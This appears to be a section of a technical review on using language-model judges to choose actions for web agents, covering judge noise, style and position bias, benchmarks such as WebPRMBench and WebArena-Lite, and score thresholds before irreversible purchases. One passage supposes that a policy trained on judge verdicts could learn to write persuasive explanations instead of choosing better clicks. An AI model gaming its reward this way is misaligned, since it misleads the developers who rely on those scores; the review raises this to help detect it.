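A judge can also choose confidently between answers it scores almost the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, studied this with two answers to each of 29 questions and two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge compared each pair 50 times, in random order, and scored each answer alone 50 times on a 10-point scale. Yagubyan chose answers close in quality, and both sets averaged more than 9.

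The flip rate measures how often a judge departs from its usual verdict:

$$\text{FR}=1-\frac{\max(n_A,n_B,n_{\text{tie}})}{N}.$$

The flip rate is the share of repeated runs in which a judge departs from its most common verdict on a question. A judge that chooses A in 43 of 50 runs, for example, has a flip rate of 14%. The average was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Most verdicts were stable, but eight of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20% for each judge, and one reached 56%.

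The mean scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging can exaggerate small or nonexistent differences. The judges could declare a tie, so the format did not strictly force them to pick a winner.

Single scores were also noisy in the same data, with a standard deviation of about 0.60 around their mean. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, two single scores would put answers 0.19 apart in the wrong order about 41% of the time, and answers 0.36 apart about 34% of the time. Verdicts on pairs changed in only about 14% of runs, so comparing two answers was more repeatable than scoring each one once.

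Small score gaps also don't show that the answers were equally good. Yagubyan tested whether one set of answers scored higher across all questions and found that it didn't, but gaps on individual questions can still be real. With 50 scores for each answer, the standard error of a gap is about 0.12, so a gap of 0.36 is unlikely to be noise. The study has no independent labels, so it can't show whether the stable verdicts were right, since a judge that always favours the longer answer would also have a flip rate of zero.

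### Length, tone and language

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether an answer's style can sway judges. They recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts. Judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately. The rates were similar for all three kinds of rewriting and for judges with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

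In a second test, both answers followed all the formatting instructions, so the right verdict was a tie. When scoring each answer alone, the four judges gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

Equal scores can also mean that a scale is too coarse. On RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is labelled as better, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o's most likely scores tied 17% of the time. In 72% of those ties, the mean of its score distribution was higher for the better answer. A scorer that usually gives two answers the same score will also rarely change which one it scores higher when the tone changes.

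Tripathi and colleagues ran a third test that partly answers this objection. They paired an answer that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or all three. Judges usually identified the better answer, whether they compared the two or scored each alone. When the team gave the worse answer a more confident tone, pairwise accuracy fell sharply if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while accuracy with single scores hardly changed. Judges scoring each answer alone could therefore detect the real difference and ignore the tone. The task suits scoring, though, because a judge can check an instruction such as "exactly three paragraphs" without seeing another answer, whereas a click can rarely be checked so clearly.

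Newer judges still have some of these weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested.

The language of an answer can also bias a judge. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer written in different languages. When the question was in English, most favoured the English answer, whether or not it was correct. A preference for text that models find easy to predict may explain the bias, but only in part. Earlier studies found a similar bias when judges scored answers one at a time, so the problem affects both formats.

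These results all come from judging whole answers. Two candidate clicks on a web page include much less text that could distract a judge, and that text is usually in the same language. But some web judges are also given the policy's reason for each click, and those reasons can differ in length and confidence, as the rewritten answers did.

### The order of the candidates

Researchers measure order bias in two ways. The first, average lean, is how far the first position's share of wins departs from half when the judge sees each pair in both orders. The second is how often swapping a pair's order changes which answer the judge prefers. A judge can have no average lean and still change its preference on every pair, if it always picks the first position on half the pairs and the second position on the other half.

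*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that the average lean of 21 judges on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and was generally lower in frontier and reasoning models. The October 2026 tests of typed decision models found no order bias in any of the five newest language-model judges, and the write-up says it has "almost disappeared" from them.

Position bias persists in some recent models, however. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared judges on summaries of news articles. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent on 908 comparisons, and in 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on only 142 and had a much weaker preference for one position. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position, whereas Yagubyan reports that it favoured the first. Yagubyan's result may partly reflect a preference for answers from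 the same model, but the difference suggests that a correction measured on one task may not work on another.

Longer texts can make judges more sensitive to the order of the candidates. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on one set of long texts, GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory preferences for 78.7% of pairs when the order was swapped. The rate varied widely across judges and datasets.

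Verdicts that change with the order of the candidates are also less accurate. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners. The first verdict was right 60% to 69% of the time on pairs where the order didn't affect the verdict, but only 47% to 51% of the time, about chance, on pairs where it did. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, but even the consistent verdicts were often wrong.

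### Remedies and their costs

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each pair in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts disagree. This doubles the number of calls, and its benefit depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), it improved one of the Gemini models by a statistically significant 4.7 points on MT-Bench, but the other judges' gains were small and could have been noise. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs with clear winners, it lowered every judge's agreement with the correct answers by 3 to 13 points.

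Declaring ties can explain that loss. Suppose swapping the two candidates changes the verdict on 20% of pairs, and the first verdict is right on half of those. Calling them all ties removes correct verdicts on 10% of all pairs. An agent that breaks these ties at random would get half of them right on average.

Averaging the judge's probabilities from the two calls before choosing a winner is better than comparing its two verdicts. Suppose the judge prefers A with probability 0.90 when A comes first and 0.45 when B comes first. The verdicts disagree, so the usual rule gives a tie. The average is 0.675, which favours A because the judge was more confident when it chose A (0.90) than when it chose B (0.55).

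Wang, Zhang and Choi found that averaging the judge's probabilities before deciding raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. Both methods used the same two calls and give the same answer when the two verdicts agree, so the whole gain came from cases where the verdicts disagreed. Averaging requires access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It is also less useful if the judge writes an analysis first, because the probabilities are then often close to 0 or 1.

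Judges seldom make good use of an option to declare a tie, though offering it adds no compute. For the same Llama judge, adding the option lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on RewardBench and 1.9 on MT-Bench. A developer could instead treat averages near 0.5, say between 0.45 and 0.55, as ties, and choose the range by testing it on labelled pairs.

Repeating a judgment helps when the noise is random. Yagubyan found that a single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and that reaching 95% agreement took 11 runs. For the 15 least stable questions, 15 runs reached only 90%. In C-ToT, going from one comparison per pair to eight raised accuracy on AQuA from 61.4% to 64.7%, but used almost nine times as many prompt tokens.

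A developer can also set the judge's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose its most likely next word. This cut Yagubyan's flip rates from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. It makes verdicts more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. Rewording the prompt still changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases, and a developer who only repeated the same prompt would not notice this.

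Judging every pair in both orders may not be necessary. *Will the Judge Flip?* trained simple classifiers on a judge's internal activations to predict, from one order, whether swapping the candidates would change the judge's preference. A developer with access to the model's weights could run the second order only for pairs where the classifier predicts a change.

None of these methods removes a preference for confident or elaborate text. Tripathi and colleagues found that pairwise verdicts flipped 35% of the time even after combining both orders.

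### How far apart the candidates are

A simple model shows when comparing should help. Let d be the true difference in value between two clicks, b the pull of surface features towards the worse click, and τ the standard deviation of the random error in the estimated difference. If the error is normally distributed, the judge chooses correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\left(\frac{d-b}{\tau}\right),$$

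where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose τ is 0.14 for separate scores and 0.05 for a comparison. Suppose also that a persuasive explanation for the worse click adds 0.02 to b when the judge scores separately and 0.08 when it compares. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the pattern in the experiments: comparing is less noisy and easier to distract.

| True difference | Persuasive explanation for the worse click | Separate scores | Comparison |
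|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No | 64% | 84% |
| 0.05 | Yes | 58% | 27% |
| 0.30 | No | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.30 | Yes | 98% | Nearly 100% |

When two candidate clicks differ greatly in quality, comparing them and scoring each alone both work. When they are close in quality, comparing is more reliable if they differ only in substance, but less reliable if the weaker click looks more attractive. With these numbers, the two formats are equally accurate at a quality difference of about 0.11 when the persuasive explanation is present. Repeating the comparison when the weaker click looks more attractive would make the result worse, since a majority vote of three comparisons would be right only 18% of the time.

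The experiments fit this pattern fairly well. Singh and colleagues compared programs that differed in whether they passed hidden tests, and reading them side by side exposed the relevant difference. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote answers so that they differed in tone, which did the most damage when the real difference between the answers was small.

A false winner matters less for choosing a step than for ranking chatbots, because an agent loses nothing by following an arbitrary preference between two equally good clicks. In the second row of the table, the wrong click is only 0.05 worse, so the agent loses an average of just 0.037 in value per choice when the judge compares and 0.021 when it scores. The harm can accumulate if a developer also trains the policy on the verdicts, since the policy may learn to write more persuasive explanations instead of choosing better clicks.

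A developer can check for this by adapting the test that Tripathi and colleagues used. The judge first compares two clicks, each with the policy's original reason. The developer then rewrites the losing click's reason in a more confident tone, without changing the click, and reruns the comparison. If the verdict often flips, the judge should see the clicks without the reasons, or score each one separately.

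## Evidence from web agents

Most of the tests described so far used whole answers. The main evidence on single web actions comes from WebPRMBench, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 1,150 recorded states, each with one right action and four rejected ones.

### Building WebPRMBench

The states come from four environments. Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites, supplies 707. WorkArena, which covers office work in enterprise software, supplies 212. WebArena, which uses simulated websites, supplies 201, and AssistantBench, a set of open-ended tasks on live websites, supplies 30.

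The Mind2Web states appear to be the same 707 that Kim and colleagues assembled from expert demonstrations for an earlier benchmark. For the other environments, Zhang and colleagues started from successful agent runs that human experts had checked. They kept the runs with the fewest steps, and annotators cut any remaining detours. The right action at each state is therefore the next step on the shortest known path.

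The team got the rejected actions by sampling alternatives from several language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used rules to remove alternatives that might still work, and people reviewed the rest. The team also cut the models' stated reasons to a fixed length so that formatting would help a judge less.

These checks make the labels more reliable but the test easier. The team kept only actions that were clearly invalid or made no progress, so the benchmark contains few choices between a good click and a slightly better one. It therefore provides little evidence of how well a judge would choose between two clicks worth 0.75 and 0.70.

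The benchmark may also contain some wrong labels. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, manually checked 100 rejected actions from WebArbiter's training data and found that 30 were valid alternatives. The benchmark went through more human review than the training data, so its error rate is probably lower.

### Best-of-N results

The table shows best-of-N accuracy in per cent. WebArbiter-7B and WebArbiter-8B received the same training but started from different base models. Zhang and colleagues report the mean of the four environments. The last column leaves out Mind2Web because the training pairs for both WebArbiter and Web-Shepherd, the checklist scorer, come from websites in that collection.

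| Judge | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Mean of four | Mean without Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.9 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 56.9 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5 | 62.4 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 73.7 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 | 43.3 | 33.1 |
| WebArbiter-7B | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 74.6 | 69.6 |
| WebArbiter-8B | 94.1 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 65.4 | 76.7 | 70.8 |

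WebArbiter-7B leads GPT-5 by 9.1 points overall, but most of that lead comes from Mind2Web, the environment it trained on. Without Mind2Web, the lead is only 3.1 points. Of the 443 states outside Mind2Web, WebArbiter-7B gets about 308 right and GPT-5 gets 300. This is still a good result for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Web-Shepherd-8B does well on Mind2Web and poorly elsewhere. On WorkArena it is only slightly above the 20% expected from random scores. Kim and colleagues had reported much better results on WebArena, where the scorer ranked the right action first in 94% of 69 states using its own checklists. The two papers roughly agree on Mind2Web (77% and 74%), so Zhang and colleagues probably ran the scorer as intended. The gap on WebArena more likely comes from the choice of states and rejected actions.

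### Losing one comparison or several

GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini have almost equal pairwise accuracy (82.1% and 82.6%), but GPT-5's best-of-N accuracy is 8.6 points higher because the two models' errors are spread differently across states.

Each state has four comparisons, of which GPT-5 gets 0.71 wrong on average and GPT-4o-mini gets 0.69 wrong. GPT-5 makes at least one error in 34.5% of states and averages about 2.1 errors in those states. GPT-4o-mini makes at least one error in 43.1% of states and averages about 1.6 in those. If errors were independent, a judge with 82% accuracy would average about 1.3 errors in the states where it made any. Both models' errors are therefore clustered in particular states, and GPT-5's are more clustered than GPT-4o-mini's.

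Clustered errors harm an agent less than scattered ones, because three wrong comparisons at one state lead to at most one wrong click. The errors could cluster for at least two reasons. If the judge is wrong about what the right action does, it will rate that action too low against every alternative. It will also be marked wrong several times if the labelled action isn't really the best one, so some of GPT-5's errors may be errors in the labels.

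Scattered errors are easier to fix by repeating the comparison. When Zhang and colleagues sampled up to 32 verdicts per comparison from WebArbiter, best-of-N accuracy rose more than pairwise accuracy. Across all the models they tested, the two measures were still closely correlated (0.84 to 0.96, depending on the environment).

### How much comparison contributes

WebArbiter differs from Web-Shepherd in its base model, the text it writes, its training method and the number of candidates it reads. Zhang and colleagues' ablations help separate the effects of some of these differences. All the judges in the next table use the same 7-billion-parameter base model and read two candidates together. "Principles" are the weighted criteria that WebArbiter writes before comparing the candidates.

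| Training | Mind2Web | Mean of the other three | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 44.0 | 42.8 |
| Verdict only | 60.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, prompted to use principles | 88.0 | 49.0 | 58.8 |
| Distilled reasoning without principles, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 42.1 | 55.2 |
| Distilled reasoning with principles | 63.4 | 59.2 | 60.3 |
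| Full WebArbiter training | 89.5 | 69.6 | 74.6 |

Presenting two candidates together is not enough, since the untrained judge is given both and reaches only 42.8%. Training raises the result by more than 30 points with the same input format.

Reinforcement learning without distillation more than doubled accuracy on Mind2Web but lowered it in the other environments, from 44.0% to 35.8%. The judge seems to have learned patterns specific to the training websites. Distilled reasoning without principles gave the highest accuracy on Mind2Web but slightly lower accuracy elsewhere than the untrained judge. Zhang and colleagues think that without explicit criteria, the judge justifies whichever action looks plausible. Distilled reasoning with principles improved on the untrained judge in every environment, and reinforcement learning then added ten points outside Mind2Web.

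The judge trained only to give a verdict comes closest to testing comparison alone. It beats Web-Shepherd-8B by 12.5 points. The full WebArbiter beats Web-Shepherd-8B by 31.3 points, so about 19 points of its lead come from reasoning and reinforcement learning. Comparison could explain at most the other 12.5 points, some of which may instead come from the different base models and outputs of the judge and Web-Shepherd-8B. On Mind2Web, however, Web-Shepherd-8B beats the verdict-only judge, 73.7% to 60.9%.

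WebArbiter's main tables and appendices don't include a pointwise scorer with the same base model, data and two-stage training, which would settle whether comparing steps works better than scoring each alone. The later study by Peng and colleagues also trains only judges that compare candidates.

A rougher comparison is possible for models without special training. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini score one action at a time on the 707 Mind2Web states, and Zhang and colleagues had the same models compare actions in pairs. The table combines results from the two papers and shows how often each model ranked the right action first. The checklist columns show results with a checklist written either by the model itself or by the benchmark's developers.

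| Judge | Score from 1 to 5 | Score with own checklist | Score with reference checklist | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.9 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 31.1 | 36.5 | 50.5 | 52.6 |

Pairwise comparison does best for both models, even though the judge has to choose correctly in four separate comparisons. But the methods use different prompts, and scoring on a five-point scale produces many ties. GPT-4o-mini's 12.9% is below the 20% expected from random scores, which suggests that ties counted as errors. Scoring with a good checklist closes nearly all of the gap for GPT-4o and about three quarters of it for GPT-4o-mini. For these models, much of the weakness of separate scoring seems to come from asking for only a number.

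### Newer models and harder pairs

Peng and colleagues tested several 2026 models on WebPRMBench, leaving out Mind2Web because it overlaps with the training data. Best-of-N accuracy was 68.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 64.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5's published accuracy on the same three environments is 66.5%. None of these models beat GPT-5 by more than about two points, though neither the Gemini nor the Claude model was its developer's strongest. Wrong labels may limit how high any judge can score.

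The same paper reports that in only 24% of WebArbiter's training pairs, both candidates use the same type of action on elements that exist on the page. In many of the others, the rejected action refers to a missing element or is the wrong type for its element, such as typing into a link. A judge can often reject such an action without looking at the alternative, so these pairs give it little practice at comparing.

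To create harder pairs, Peng and colleagues combined recorded runs on each website into a graph of page elements and the order in which people used them. A program picked wrong actions from the graph, such as clicking "Feb 25" in a booking calendar when the right date was "Jan 28". A stronger model judged each pair five times, and the team discarded pairs where it preferred the supposedly wrong action all five times. The method raised the share of close pairs to 75%. In a manual check of 100 rejected actions, 12 were valid alternatives, compared with 30 in WebArbiter's data.

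The next table shows the mean across the three environments for judges trained on about 10,000 examples of each kind. The judges learned to reproduce written reasoning and a verdict, without reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Untrained | WebArbiter's examples | Peng and colleagues' examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 55.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.5 | 57.4 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.0 | 64.6 | 68.3 |

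WebArbiter's examples improved the oldest model by 11 points and the newest by less than one, possibly because newer models have already learned most of what those examples cover. The harder pairs still added about four points.

But the share of close pairs can't be the whole explanation. The team built another dataset with the same share but chose the wrong actions from the current page alone, without the graph. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 42.0% with that dataset, 43.5% with WebArbiter's and 51.3% with the full method. How the team chose the wrong actions evidently mattered more than whether both candidates had the same form.

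### Showing the judge what each action would do

A web judge normally has to infer where a click leads, so some developers add a world model, a second model that predicts the next page for each candidate step. Earlier world models were trained to generate either the page's accessibility tree or a written summary of the change. A full tree mostly repeats content that the click doesn't affect, while a summary may omit an important change.

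*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (September 2026) trains the predictions to distinguish between actions. The training data come from recorded runs on WebArena's sites. Different runs sometimes reached the same page and then took different actions, which gave the team 7,730 pages with several actions and the real result of each.

Suppose one of those pages is the shoe list. The world model reads the task, the history, the page and click A, and writes a short prediction ẑ of the next page. A separate model J then sees only this prediction and two real pages: s^A, which followed click A, and s^B, which followed click B. It has to pick the page that matches the prediction. The world model's reward is

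$$R=\mathbf{1}\big[J(\hat z,s^A,s^B)=s^A\big]+0.4\,R_{\text{format}},$$

where the last term rewards the correct output format. "The page shows running shoes" could fit both results and would earn the first reward only by luck. "The same list now starts with the cheapest pair" identifies the result of click A.

On held-out pages, the matching model picked the right result 80.8% of the time. With predictions from WebWorld-8B, an earlier model that writes accessibility trees, it was right 70.2% of the time. A model trained on the same data to reproduce the full tree reached 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. The new predictions averaged 92 tokens, compared with 413 for WebWorld-8B's.

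The team then added these predictions to the input of a pairwise judge trained only to give a verdict, with the same setup as Zhang and colleagues' verdict-only judge.

| Information about each action's result | Mind2Web | Mean of the other three | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| WebWorld-8B's prediction | 73.2 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| Prediction trained to tell actions apart | 89.4 | 67.1 | 72.7 |

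The judge's Best-of-N accuracy rose from 55.8% to 72.7%, almost as high as WebArbiter-7B's 74.6%, although the judge writes no analysis and was not trained with reinforcement learning. Any reasonable prediction seems to help, but the benefit of the new training method is less clear, because outside Mind2Web its predictions led WebWorld-8B's by only 1.4 points.

The world model predicts the result of each click separately, so a pointwise scorer could receive the same predictions, though the paper doesn't test one that does. The verdict-only judge lacked, among other things, information about each click's consequences, which a second candidate can't supply.

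Predictions also helped judges that had no training on preferences. For one with 7 billion parameters, best-of-N accuracy rose from 42.8% to 51.5% with WebWorld-8B's predictions and to 54.7% with the new ones. WebWorld-8B's predictions raised best-of-N accuracy even though they lowered pairwise accuracy from 77.6% to 75.6%. One possible reason is that the quality of the prediction for the right action affects all four of its comparisons, which makes errors more clustered.

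### When predictions add little

Two later studies found much less benefit from predictions. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents that operate desktop software with the help of tutorials. Each of the 360 tasks came with step-by-step instructions, either taken from a human-verified web page or written by Gemini 3.8 Flash. The policy model proposed three actions, then acted as judge and ranked them.

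The team gave some judges written predictions of what would follow each action and gave others real screenshots, obtained by carrying out each action in a virtual machine and then resetting the machine. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed within 50 steps.

| Judge's information about the future | Qwen3-VL-32B, no tutorial | Qwen3-VL-32B, tutorial | Qwen3.8-27B, tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
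| None | 47.4 | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| Written prediction, one step | 48.2 | 54.0 | 71.7 |
| Written prediction, two steps | 49.4 | 51.5 | 70.2 |
| Real screenshots, one step | 46.8 | 57.5 | 70.7 |
| Real screenshots, two steps | 50.6 | 57.7 | 70.1 |

With tutorials, even real screenshots made no significant difference. A tutorial already describes what many actions do, so the judge has less to learn from seeing the result. Without tutorials, two steps of real screenshots improved success by about three points, but one step didn't help.

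Better predictions wouldn't solve this problem, because the screenshots were already accurate. Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini to classify 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had seen these screenshots. The most common cause of failure was that the agent misjudged whether it had finished the task. The second most common was that the judge failed to identify which action made progress, and it often repeated one that had already failed.

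The two papers differ in several ways that could explain their results. Nguyen and colleagues used untrained judges on desktop tasks, whereas the biggest gain in *Discriminative World Models* came from a judge trained to use predictions. WebPRMBench consists largely of clear mistakes, which a prediction can expose. In a live task, a competent policy may propose three actions that all look reasonable one step later.

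In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied phone agents and found that the gain from the same next-screen predictions depended on how the developer presented them to the judge. They also trained a model to score candidate actions directly, without predicting the next screen. It raised task success by 5.8 to 16.4 percentage points for three policies and beat methods that used predictions. On apps outside the training data, every method that used predictions did worse than following the policy's own confidence.

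### Live tasks on WebArena-Lite

A judge's accuracy on recorded states matters only if it helps an agent finish tasks. Several teams have tested whether judges help on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks with corrected grading. At each step, the policy proposes five actions and the judge chooses one. WebArbiter makes this choice through a knockout tournament. The table shows percentage success rates with GPT-4o as the policy. The last three figures are shares of all tasks, and the others are unweighted means of the success rates on the five sites.

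| Results from | How the agent chose each action | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Policy proposed one action | 31.9 |
| Kim and colleagues | Web-Shepherd-8B scored five | 40.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini judged five | 33.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | WebArbiter-7B compared five | 47.0 |
| Peng and colleagues | Judge trained on WebArbiter's examples compared five | 38.2 |
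| Peng and colleagues | Judge trained on harder pairs compared five | 46.1 |
| *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* | Policy proposed one action | 13.9 |
| *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* | GPT-4o ranked five | 21.8 |
| *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* | GPT-4o ranked five with predictions | 28.5 |

Without a judge, the same policy completed 31.5% of all tasks in one paper (its mean across the sites was 31.9%) and 13.9% in another. *Discriminative World Models* notes that results can vary with the software that connects the agent to the browser. The 18-point gap between the two baselines is larger than most of the gains attributed to judges, so only results from the same paper are safely comparable. Comparing across papers would make the best agent in *Discriminative World Models* appear worse than GPT-4o with no help.

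This affects the main claim about WebArbiter. Zhang and colleagues copied the results for Web-Shepherd and the baseline from the earlier paper instead of rerunning them. The task sets also seem to differ, since the percentages for individual sites fit 165 tasks for the copied results and 155 for the new ones. With GPT-4o as the policy, WebArbiter's agent completed 72 of 155 tasks and Web-Shepherd's completed 65 of 165. With GPT-4o-mini, they completed 63 and 57. A gap of about seven percentage points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance, even if the software had been identical.

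The comparison with GPT-4o-mini as the judge is more reliable, because Zhang and colleagues ran both judges themselves. WebArbiter raised the mean success rate across the sites from 33.0% to 47.0%, and the number of completed tasks from 50 to 72. This is good evidence that training improves a judge, but it doesn't test whether comparing two steps works better than scoring each one alone.

Results for GPT-4o-mini as both policy and judge come slightly closer to such a test. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the agent completed 23.6% of tasks without a judge, 15.8% when the model scored each action alone, and 24.2% when it scored them with a checklist. Zhang and colleagues report 24.5% with the same model as judge and no checklist scorer, though on a smaller set of tasks. For this model, the checklist and Zhang and colleagues' judging setup gave similar success rates, and neither clearly improved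 on accepting the policy's first proposal.

Accuracy on recorded states can also be a poor guide to live success. In Peng and colleagues' study, the judge trained on WebArbiter's examples had a best-of-N accuracy of 64.6% outside Mind2Web, almost twice Web-Shepherd-8B's 33.1%. Yet its agent's live success rate was 38.2%, slightly below the 40.7% copied for Web-Shepherd. Differences in software may explain some of this discrepancy. Another likely reason is that the rejected actions in WebPRMBench don't resemble the alternatives GPT-4o proposes on a live page.

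Judges also help less where the policy already does well. GPT-4o completed 56.3% of the GitLab tasks on its own, 56.7% with WebArbiter, 46.9% with Web-Shepherd and 41.2% with the judge trained on harder pairs. Peng and colleagues suggest that GitLab's pages differ too much from the consumer websites in the training data.

*Discriminative World Models* ran all three of its agents with the same software. Letting GPT-4o choose among five of its own proposals raised the number of completed tasks from 23 to 36 out of 165, and adding the world model's predictions raised it by another 11, to 47. This second gain is useful if it holds up, but it comes from one policy on one set of simulated sites, which also supplied the world model's training data.

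## When an absolute score is needed

In the WebArena-Lite tests, at every step the agent executed the proposal the judge ranked highest, even if all five were poor. Executing a poor proposal usually does little harm when the agent can press the back button, but it can do a lot of harm at a checkout.

### The better of two harmful clicks

Suppose the size filter has reset, so the agent's basket holds shoes in size 43 instead of 42, and all sales are final. The policy proposes clicking "Place order" with standard delivery (C) or with express delivery (D). Both buy shoes that don't fit, but D also wastes money on faster delivery. A pairwise judge correctly picks C, perhaps with probability 0.95. That probability measures how clearly C beats D, not whether C is worth doing. Repeating the comparison would only make the agent more likely to place the order.

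An accurate pointwise scorer would give both clicks a value close to 0. But a harmless, pointless scroll on a sold-out page also has a step value of 0. The scorer can separate wasted steps from damaging ones only if its training labels account for the damage.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. Experts labeled 8,509 steps by tool-using agents as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful). But the −1 label doesn't distinguish a misread search result from a deleted file.

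### How high the score must be

Let p be the chance that the order is right, and count a right order as worth 1. If a wrong order costs L and asking the user first is worth u, the agent should buy only when

$$p-(1-p)L>u,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{u+L}{1+L}.$$

With L = 4 and u = 0.5, the threshold is 0.90. If a wrong order did no harm beyond the failed task, the threshold would be 0.50.

If the scorer overestimates the chance of success, the agent can clear the 0.90 threshold and buy when it should ask. For example, if the score is 0.92 but the true chance is 0.80, buying has an expected payoff of 0, while asking is worth 0.5. Choosing the highest score makes overestimates more likely. If five clicks are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest score is too high by about 0.12 on average.

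The wording of the prompt can also move a judge's threshold. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5 on a benchmark of good and bad actions from desktop tasks. With one prompt template, GPT-5 recognised 92.3% of the good actions and 61.6% of the bad ones. With another, it recognised 64.8% and 86.0%.

Suppose 50 of an agent's next 1,000 proposed actions are bad. At these rates, the lenient prompt would let 19 of them through and block 73 good actions, while the strict prompt would let 7 through and block 334 good actions. A developer might want the strict prompt at the payment button and the lenient one everywhere else.

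Shang and colleagues' own system recognised 87.8% of the good actions and 73.9% of the bad ones. But it judges an action partly by what happened afterwards, so it can't stop a purchase in advance.

### Giving the judge a way out

Supporters of pairwise judges can reply that stopping is also an action. If the developer adds "ask the user to confirm the size" to the candidates, the judge can prefer it to both C and D. In a knockout, this takes one more call. The extra candidate also gives a pair-trained scorer the zero point it lacks, because the unknown shift b(s) cancels in

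$$r(s,C)-r(s,\text{ask}).$$

A positive difference means that the scorer ranks placing the order above asking.

The judge still has to rank asking higher when asking is better. Training pairs from people completing tasks probably contain few such cases, and a judge trained on few examples of agents stopping may always favor continuing, or favor stopping too often. "Do nothing" is also a poor candidate if it returns the agent to the same page with the same proposals, so it has to end the run or hand control to someone.

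A developer can instead let the judge pick the best click and have a pointwise scorer check only the winner. For five clicks, a knockout takes four comparisons, so adding one score makes five calls, the same as scoring every click. Picking the click with the highest score tends to select one that was scored too high. Letting the judge pick avoids most of this bias if the scorer's errors are unrelated to the judge's. The scorer also doesn't have to distinguish a score of 0.75 from 0.70 unless the threshold lies between them.

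A pairwise judge can also partly handle the choice between branches if "Go back to the results page" is one of the candidate steps. It can then reject the current branch without comparing two pages directly. This fails after an irreversible action, and even when going back is possible, the judge has to infer from the history what the earlier page still offers.

Absolute step labels are more convenient for comparing finished runs because the runs needn't share states. Fan and colleagues used five models to choose one of eight runs on each task in GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. Using a model's step labels to choose among the runs it predicted would succeed raised accuracy by 1.9 to 15.0 percentage points over taking the first of those runs.

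### Finding the first error

A finished run usually contains one action per state, so there may be no alternative to compare it with. A judge could rank the run's steps against one another, but the ranking would have a worst step even if the run had no errors. Finding the first error requires judging whether each step is correct, with the option of finding no error.

Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models on this task. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning, matched the experts' labels on 81.6% of steps but correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any, in only 65.8% of runs. The team examined two models' mistakes in detail. Both models labeled too many steps +1 and had the most trouble classifying neutral steps. A threshold on such labels would often miss the steps it was meant to catch.

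### Training the policy on binary step scores

Developers can also use step scores to train the policy to propose better clicks. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang et al., 2026) argues that training tolerates errors better than run-time selection, where the agent acts on a single wrong verdict.

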